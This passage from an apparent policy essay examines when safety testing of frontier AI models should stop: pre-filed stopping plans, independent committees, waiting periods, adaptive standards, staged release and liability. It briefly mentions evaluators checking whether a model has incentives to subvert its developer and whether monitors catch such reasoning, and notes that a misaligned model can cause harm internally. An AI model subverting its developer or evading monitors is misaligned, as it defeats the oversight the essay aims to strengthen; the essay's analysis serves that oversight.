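A shortage of qualified evaluators limits random assignment. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Few can test for biological weapons, for example, so a random draw might send a model to one that can't. The fund could avoid this by drawing only from evaluators qualified to test for the relevant danger. Even a draw between two removes the incentive to be lenient, because leniency doesn't improve either one's odds of being chosen. Where only one organisation is qualified, random assignment achieves nothing, and the decision-maker has to rely on rechecks and a guaranteed right to publish.

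Better pay might also increase the number of outside evaluators. In Gujarat, more auditing firms volunteered for the experiment than the researchers needed, probably because it paid well. The supply of evaluators for advanced AI models would grow more slowly, though, because they are much harder to train than pollution auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could combine their expertise for a single audit.

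An unreleased model is valuable, so a developer will be reluctant to open it to an organisation it didn't choose. Evaluators already have ways to limit the risk of leaks. For example, METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Charnock and colleagues argue that working on the developer's premises allows stronger physical security than remote testing, although an evaluator in the building may also come across secrets unrelated to the tests. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take home.

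Supervision also has a drawback, since it shows the developer where the evaluator is looking. The developer could instead be allowed to reject an assigned evaluator on security grounds, if it explained its reasons to the body that made the assignment. That body would have to limit the number of rejections, or the developer could keep rejecting evaluators until it got the one it wanted.

**A new evaluator starts without knowledge of the developer's earlier models.** Someone who has tested the last three knows where the weaknesses were and will notice what has changed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of AI evaluation in Africa, finds that single-project funding can produce good individual evaluations, but not the capacity to follow a system through its updates or build expertise over time. Drawing a new evaluator for each release would cause the same problem.

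This is a good argument against frequent draws, but not against assignment. The fund could assign an evaluator for a fixed term, perhaps three years, which the developer can't shorten and the evaluator can't renew. The evaluator would then have time to learn the developer's systems, and nothing it found would affect how long it stayed. Its staff might still hope for jobs at the company afterwards, so they would need a cooling-off period before working there. Terms could also overlap by a few months so that the incoming evaluator could learn the work by rerunning some of its predecessor's tests on the same saved models. The fund could use the results as a recheck.

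## Fixing the stopping point in advance

One way to make testing end at the right point is to choose an evaluator with nothing to gain. Another is to set that point before anyone sees a result, so that the tester's motives matter less.

In the running example, suppose the tester gains 60 from release and spends 1 on each batch, but the decision-maker requires a lead of at least seven for release. The tester then does best to give up at a deficit of three, which earns it 13.4 on average, compared with 12.7 for giving up at two and 13.0 at four. The bounds of seven and three are the same ones that a tester with no stake would choose. Fixing the threshold raises the value of the procedure from −8.7 to 11.6 per model, even though the tester's stake in release is unchanged.

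This tester needs no rule for when to give up, because it pays for the batches. But if release were worth less than about 24 to it, it wouldn't run any, and no safe model could pass. The tester also has to believe that the threshold won't change. If it expects the decision-maker to settle for a lead of three, it will stop at three.

### A plan filed with an outsider

The simplest way to fix the threshold is to write it into a plan and give the plan to somebody outside the company before the first test. The plan specifies the model, the tests, the budget, the two bounds and what happens after a failure. Doing this mainly prevents unsafe releases, because the tester can no longer stop when the results happen to look good, abandon a bad test campaign unnoticed or decide afterwards what counts as a failure.

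A plan is precise enough if two strangers given only the plan and the results would agree on whether testing was over. OpenAI's requirement that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm did not meet this standard.

Developers have already shown that they can commit to predictions before seeing data. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method in which a new model rewrites the last reply in real conversations with an older one. The researchers count how often the new model misbehaves and use that rate to predict its behaviour after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before they had access to any usage data. Across the models they studied, when the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed significantly, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard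 tests, which is barely better than chance. The GPT-5.4 predictions are the most convincing part, because the researchers analysed the three older models only after the real results were known. A stopping plan has to record not only what the researchers expect to happen, as these predictions did, but also what the company will do about it.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, has published the four claims it will check over four months, including that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Apollo will also report the questions it couldn't assess, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Announcing the claims first makes it harder to drop an awkward one later, but a list of claims and an end date don't set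 a threshold for release.

A one-page plan for the running example could look like this.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model | The developer files a fingerprint of the exact version with the auditor. Any change to the model, its filters or its standing instructions makes it a new version. |
| Tests | The auditor holds the questions and draws new ones for every batch. |
| Scoring | A written rule, attached to the plan, decides whether a batch is good or bad. Graders who don't know the current lead settle unclear cases. |
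| Release threshold | Testing ends and the developer may release the model at a lead of seven good batches. |
| Give-up point | Testing ends and the developer withholds the model at a deficit of three. |
| Budget | The developer pays for 60 batches in advance and gets back the price of any it doesn't use. |
| Unfinished testing | If testing ends for any other reason, the developer withholds the model. |
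| Repairs | A repaired model starts again at a deficit of one. The developer may do this twice. |
| Changes | Nobody may relax the plan after the first batch. Later changes apply to the next model. |
| Report | The auditor publishes the plan, every result and the reason testing ended, whatever the outcome. |

The batch budget is generous. Only about 1 model in 400 would still be between the bounds after 60 batches, and withholding those models lowers the procedure's expected value by about 0.1. A budget of 40 batches would lower it by 0.8.

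The rule for where a repaired model restarts needs more thought. A model at the give-up point has a one in nine chance of being safe. Restarting it at zero, where the chance is one in two, assumes the repair makes 44% of unsafe models safe. Restarting it at a deficit of one assumes 25%, which is still a guess, but the developer has to defend it before the model has failed. If the repairs don't make the model any safer, an unsafe model gets three chances and passes 1.3% of the time. With 20 chances starting from zero, it would pass 13% of the time.

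The line on unfinished testing matters most. If a deadline fell after ten batches, just over half of all models would still be between the bounds, and 27% of those would be unsafe. Releasing them by default would cause an average loss of 45 per model tested, far more than the value of the whole procedure. The proposed American framework has this weakness, since a developer could release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline.

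Somebody may think of an important new danger during testing, so the plan should let the auditor add tests for it. Because the plan can't be relaxed, late changes can only make release harder. This drawback is tolerable in the example, where using a threshold of eight instead of seven lowers the expected value by only 0.5. A real plan would also need a second kind of test, with its own bounds, to catch dangers that the first kind can't detect.

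The easiest way to evade the plan is to test the model privately first. This is harmless if the developer uses its own questions, since weeding out bad models early saves the auditor's time, but it does a lot of harm if the developer has the auditor's questions and can train on them. A developer could also file separate plans for 20 variants of one model and release whichever passed, so the auditor should publish how many plans each developer has filed.

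### A committee that watches the results

Many drug trials have an independent monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and statisticians who review the results while the trial is running. They compare the results with a stopping boundary, such as O'Brien and Fleming's, and advise the sponsor to continue or stop. The sponsor normally doesn't see the comparison between the two groups, so it can't end the trial on a lucky result. The committee can also use its judgement about dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the trial plan.

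In the blood pressure trial CONVINCE, the monitoring board kept the results from Pharmacia, so the company couldn't choose to stop when the results favored its drug, but the board couldn't make the company continue. Pharmacia was already selling the drug and could keep selling it without finishing the trial. A committee for AI testing would have more power if the developer couldn't release a model until the committee declared the tests complete.

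Keeping the results from an AI developer would be much harder than keeping them from Pharmacia. Pharmacia couldn't run a second trial of 16,602 patients to find out how the first was progressing, whereas an AI developer has the model and can run similar tests overnight. Its engineers also need to see failures to repair them. The committee could withhold some tests and show the engineers the rest, but then the engineers couldn't learn from failures on the withheld tests until testing was over.

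In AI, the committee would mainly decide when testing is complete, rather than keep the results secret. A committee whose members had no stake in release would reduce unsafe releases, although members who feared blame might withhold too many safe models. A developer could evade the committee's control by choosing sympathetic members, or by withdrawing a model when the first batches of tests went badly and resubmitting it under a new name. The committee should therefore keep its own count of abandoned tests.

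OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a superficially similar process with three stages: research, use by employees, and release. A model has a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Requiring it to pass a review at each stage is better than holding one review just before launch, when a delay is most expensive. But the Safety Advisory Group, which may look at these decisions, consists of OpenAI's own leaders, so it isn't independent in the way that a drug trial's committee is.

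### A minimum waiting period

A waiting period sets the earliest date on which testing can end. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 11, 2026) proposed a waiting period that an outsider could check. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). For the next X days, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. A legislature would set X, perhaps starting at 10 days and rising to as many as 90, because some problems of more capable models take longer to surface.

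The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. The developer could also continue training during the wait. annawang decided against blocking it because developers would then offer fewer checkpoints for testing.

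The wait starts before employees use the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that before any customer has access, a developer's staff can misuse a model, a misaligned model can do harm inside the company, and someone can steal the weights. Delaying only the public release also lets the developer keep using the model internally. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes such delays unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

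A waiting period removes the reward for finishing early, since the developer can't use the model any sooner, but it doesn't require anyone to test. Suppose that in the running example each batch takes a day, the tests cost the tester nothing, and the decision-maker approves at a lead of three. Without a waiting period, the tester gets one in eight unsafe models released. A 14-day wait changes nothing if the tester can stop whenever it likes, because it will stop at a lead of three and wait out the remaining days. If it has to run a batch every day and every result counts, it gets only 5.6% of unsafe models released, and the value to the decision-maker rises from 0 to 16.5 per model. A law that sets a waiting period should therefore also set a minimum amount of testing.

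Even then, the end of the legal waiting period isn't evidence that a model is safe. A model that has reached a lead of two after 14 days should stay in testing, but a developer that has waited out the period may feel entitled to release it. The wait is also the same length for models that need two days of tests and models that need two months. The hash covers the weights but not the filters and instructions around them, which developers sometimes change in the last days before release.

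Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a waiting period to limit how fast AI systems improve their successors. This limit is one of five principles for legislation in his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the period.

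Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model, and their ranges are very wide. They don't measure how many dangerous models the extra testing would catch.

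Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to protect the model's weights from theft. That may make the next model safer, but it doesn't by itself give testers more time with the finished model.

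Amodei has also suggested checkpoints as an alternative to an open-ended pause. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that had reached a set level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance. This is much closer to a release threshold than to a fixed wait, and in principle it is the better rule because it requires more testing only when the evidence is weak. But somebody has to judge the evidence. Lifland thinks that evidence-based conditions are the wrong way to slow development at present, and that the poor state of risk assessment makes disputed judgements unavoidable. A fixed wait avoids this problem because anyone can check whether 60 days have passed. The sensible course is to require both, with the wait as a minimum and any further delay dependent on the evidence.

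### Standards that depend on the results so far

A tester facing a fixed threshold may give up on a safe model after bad early results. Economists have designed approval rules that keep the tester working without making release too easy.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) mentions a design by the economist McClellan in which the regulator lowers the standard if earlier experiments were unsuccessful. The tester is about to quit at that point, so a regulator who insists on the original standard gets no more evidence.

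We can try the idea in the version of the running example where each batch shrinks later payoffs by 2% and the tester gains 60 from release. If the standard is fixed at a lead of seven, the tester gives up at a deficit of two. Suppose the decision-maker instead announces that the standard will start at seven but fall to six if the tester ever reaches that deficit.

| Standard | Unsafe share of released models | Safe models withheld | Value to decision-maker | Value to tester |
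|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at seven | 0.8% | 24.9% | 15.2 | 7.8 |
| Fixed at six | 1.5% | 12.3% | 17.1 | 9.9 |
| Seven, falling to six | 0.9% | 12.4% | 17.2 | 8.0 |

The falling standard releases almost as few unsafe models as the strict one and withholds almost as few safe models as the lenient one. The decision-maker gains only slightly over a fixed standard of six, because the tester takes longer to satisfy her and the delay offsets some of the benefit. In about one release in seven, a model recovers from the early deficit to reach a lead of six, and she has to keep her promise even though she would prefer to ask for another batch. She would also have to explain to the public why she approved that model on weaker evidence than the others.

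A tester could abuse the design by making early tests go badly for some harmless reason, such as a faulty set-up, and then asking to exclude those results once the standard had fallen. The decision-maker can prevent this by counting every batch, as the plan above does.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose keeping the standard fixed and subsidizing part of the cost of testing instead. In each round of their scheme, the developer chooses the size of the next trial, pays for it and shows the regulator the results. The regulator turns the results into an e-value, the measure of evidence that stays valid whenever testing stops, and multiplies it by the evidence from earlier rounds. She approves the product as soon as the combined evidence reaches a level set in advance. Until then, the developer may drop out or continue, up to a fixed number of rounds.

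Suppose a product has to succeed more than half the time. The evidence starts at 1, and the formula multiplies it by about 1.46 for each success and 0.54 for each failure. If the regulator tolerates a 5% chance of approving a product that falls short, the evidence must reach 20, which takes eight successes in a row or a longer record that includes some failures.

The regulator also promises to refund a fraction of the developer's total costs only if she approves the product. Before each round, the developer works out whether the chance of approval and a refund justifies another trial. Artola Velasco and colleagues show how to compute the developer's best plan, and from that the subsidy that is best for society. In simulations based on public data about antibiotics, the scheme raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard trials that can't stop early.

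That comparison changes more than the subsidy, so some of the 35% may come from being able to stop early. In the running example, stopping early is worth far more than any subsidy, since it raises the value from 2.5 under the best fixed plan to 11.6 under Wald's rule. The main version of the model also assumes that society benefits equally from every approved product, whether or not it works, and relies on the 5% limit to keep bad products out. For a dangerous AI model, the regulator would have to set the limit by weighing the harm, which would make it 1 in 128 in the running example.

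A subsidy is most useful when the developer has little to gain. A tester that gains 20 from release runs no tests if the threshold is seven, so no safe model is released. If the decision-maker paid half the cost of each batch as it was run, leaving delay aside, the tester would start testing and give up at a deficit of two. The decision-maker would pay about 5 per model for results worth 21 to her. Counting everyone's costs, the procedure would be worth 11.1, nearly as much as with a tester that had no stake. The largest AI developers don't need this help, but a small company or a university that releases a model for free might.

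Sometimes the date of the decision is fixed and the decision-maker can choose only when to ask for evidence. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) begins with American liver transplants. Hospitals must update each patient's illness score on a schedule that ranges from every seven days for the sickest to once a year for the least sick, and they may send extra updates at any time. Sicker patients get higher priority. The paper cites a 2021 study by Gordon and colleagues, which found that hospitals promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority but waited until the end of the permitted period to report changes that lowered it.

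The model has two periods and a state that can change between them, as an AI model can change between an early snapshot and release. Each test reveals the state at the time it is run. The agent who runs the tests wants approval whatever the results, and can hide a result but can't forge one. If the decision-maker could ignore the agent's motives, her requests for a second test wouldn't depend on the first result. When those motives matter, she often does better by asking for a second test after a good result than after a bad one.

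An AI developer whose early snapshot did well has no reason to volunteer bad news about the final version, so the regulator learns of it only by asking. If the snapshot did badly, the developer will look for good news without being asked, but it may test several times in private and show only the results that help. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez find that if tests cost the agent nothing, the decision-maker has to ignore any result she didn't request. Many automated AI tests are almost free, so a regulator should be wary of unrequested good results. Their model is very simple, with at most one test in each period and no doubt about what the result means, so it can't provide a timetable for real tests. It does give regulators a reason to ask for more evidence even when nothing looks wrong.

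### Limited release, liability and withdrawal

A decision-maker can also divide the release into stages. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either approve an AI system at once or require a limited release to a set number of users. After a limited release, the regulator uses what it has learned to either permit full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. Britain's financial regulator has let firms try out new products in this way since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have copied the approach.

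In their model, a larger trial is more likely to produce useful information, but each additional user adds less to that likelihood. If a trial with a million users were certain to reveal the risks, then under one plausible setting of the formula, a trial with 10,000 users would have a 10% chance of revealing them and a trial with 250,000 would have a 50% chance. The regulator sets the size of the trial because the developer, who expects less harm to other people than the regulator does, would choose a different size.

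A limited release can be better than another batch of tests. Suppose the developer in the running example first releases the model to a twentieth of its users, and that this reveals four out of five unsafe models before full release. If harm is proportional to the number of users, then at a lead of three the two-stage release is worth 40.5, compared with 37.2 for continued testing and 0 for immediate full release. At a lead of one, it is worth only 1.6, while continued testing is worth more than 20. So a limited release should come towards the end of testing rather than replace it.

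The calculation depends heavily on harm being proportional to the number of users. One person who gets help with a biological weapon may do most of the damage that a model could do. If all the harm can happen during the limited release, the two-stage plan in the example is worth nothing, just like full release. Vetting the first users carefully then matters much more than how many there are. Limited release also fails for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them.

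A government could instead leave the decision to the developer and make it pay for any harm. Guerreiro and colleagues explain why this falls short when the developer and the public disagree about the risk. In the running example, suppose the developer would have to pay the full 480 for an unsafe release, but begins testing with odds of 8 to 1 that its model is safe, while everyone else begins at 1 to 1. Acting honestly, the developer will wait until it puts the odds at 128 to 1. It reaches that point at a lead of four, when the public's odds are only 16 to 1. By the public's estimate, one in 17 models released at that point would be unsafe.

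Capped damages make this worse because a developer ignores any harm above the most it can be made to pay, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) point out in an earlier version of the paper. If the cap in the running example were 120, the developer would test as if it bore only a quarter of the harm and release at a lead of three. Charging developers in advance for the expected harm avoids the cap, but the government would need to know what each developer believes about the risk, and developers have an incentive to misstate it.

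The two versions of the paper differ on how well its proposal works. In the later version, which takes the system as given, testing combined with approval achieves the best outcome for society. It falls short of that in the earlier version, because the developer also chooses how ambitious a system to build and may choose badly before the regulator gets involved. The earlier version's more cautious conclusion fits AI better, since developers do choose how powerful a model to train.

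Both versions also assume that withdrawing a system is easy and ends the harm. A regulator who withdraws a popular product will face complaints from its users, and the developer's stake grows with every new customer. She should therefore set the conditions for withdrawal before the limited release begins, for the same reason that she sets the release threshold before testing.

### What current rules require

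Rules for AI testing mostly require that testing take place or that it last for a certain time. They rarely require it to continue until the evidence is strong enough.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, considers a testing period of "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. This is a useful standard for developers because few published testing windows come near it. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks, or about 20 business days, before its release in August 2025. Every disclosed outside test in miclchen's list from September 2025 to April 2026 lasted two weeks or less. But the word "most" leaves room for a developer to argue that its model is an exception. The standard also sets only a length of time, so a tester could reach day 20 with alarming results and still have complied.

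In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to police themselves. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. The accord can put people in place who would notice if testing ended too soon, but a company that ignored them would break its commitment without breaking the law.

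Amodei's proposed legislation would go much further. It would require testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and it would let the government block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a clear administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. The developer couldn't overrule a decision to block, so it would have to gather enough evidence to satisfy the government. But "unacceptable" is no more precise than "sufficiently minimize", so the law or the agency would still have to define it as a threshold before each round of testing.

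### Promises that the developer can rewrite

Without such a law, the most detailed stopping rules are those developers write for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was for a time among the strictest, because the company had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened that commitment, arguing that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe.

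This argument is serious because the public may be worse off if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place. But it applies exactly when a promise to keep testing is most useful, which is when competition gives the developer a reason to stop testing early. In the running example, a 5% chance per batch that a rival launches first moves a developer's best release point from a lead of seven to a lead of five. If the developer can revise its promise whenever its best release point moves, it will release when it would have released without the promise.

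Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) defends commitments that companies expect to revise. Thorough research on AI risk could take decades, so he would rather have companies adopt rough commitments now and improve them as problems appear, much as they develop their products. He asks critics to worry less about whether a commitment is rigorous and more about how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions it has listed as open.

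This is persuasive for the first version of a policy, since a company that can never revise a rule will be reluctant to write a strict one. But the company doesn't need to be able to revise the rule for a model it is already testing. It could promise to apply a weaker standard only to models whose tests haven't begun. If it fears a careless rival, it can also write an exception in advance, stating what kind of release by a rival would lower its threshold and by how much. An outsider could then check whether the exception applied.

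A company can also weaken a commitment without formally revising it, by keeping an easier promise that overlaps with it. In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give embedded evaluators roughly an employee's access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November but argues that their access falls short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and, by his account, didn't mention the pledge.

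Anthropic's delay to its next model has no fixed end either. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said he could extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Being willing to wait longer is better than promising a date, but only Anthropic knows how much progress would be enough. The company had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement and was worth around $1.3 trillion, so it also had investors to consider.

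Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. Outsiders also can't verify the 14-day rule, which exempts safety research and lets Anthropic decide what counts as safety research. The post concedes that some delay probably took place, because the company had already mentioned one in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

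A developer listed on a stock market could describe its stopping plan in its filings to investors, as well as sending it to an auditor. The company could still change the plan, but it would risk legal trouble if it claimed to be following a plan it had quietly dropped.
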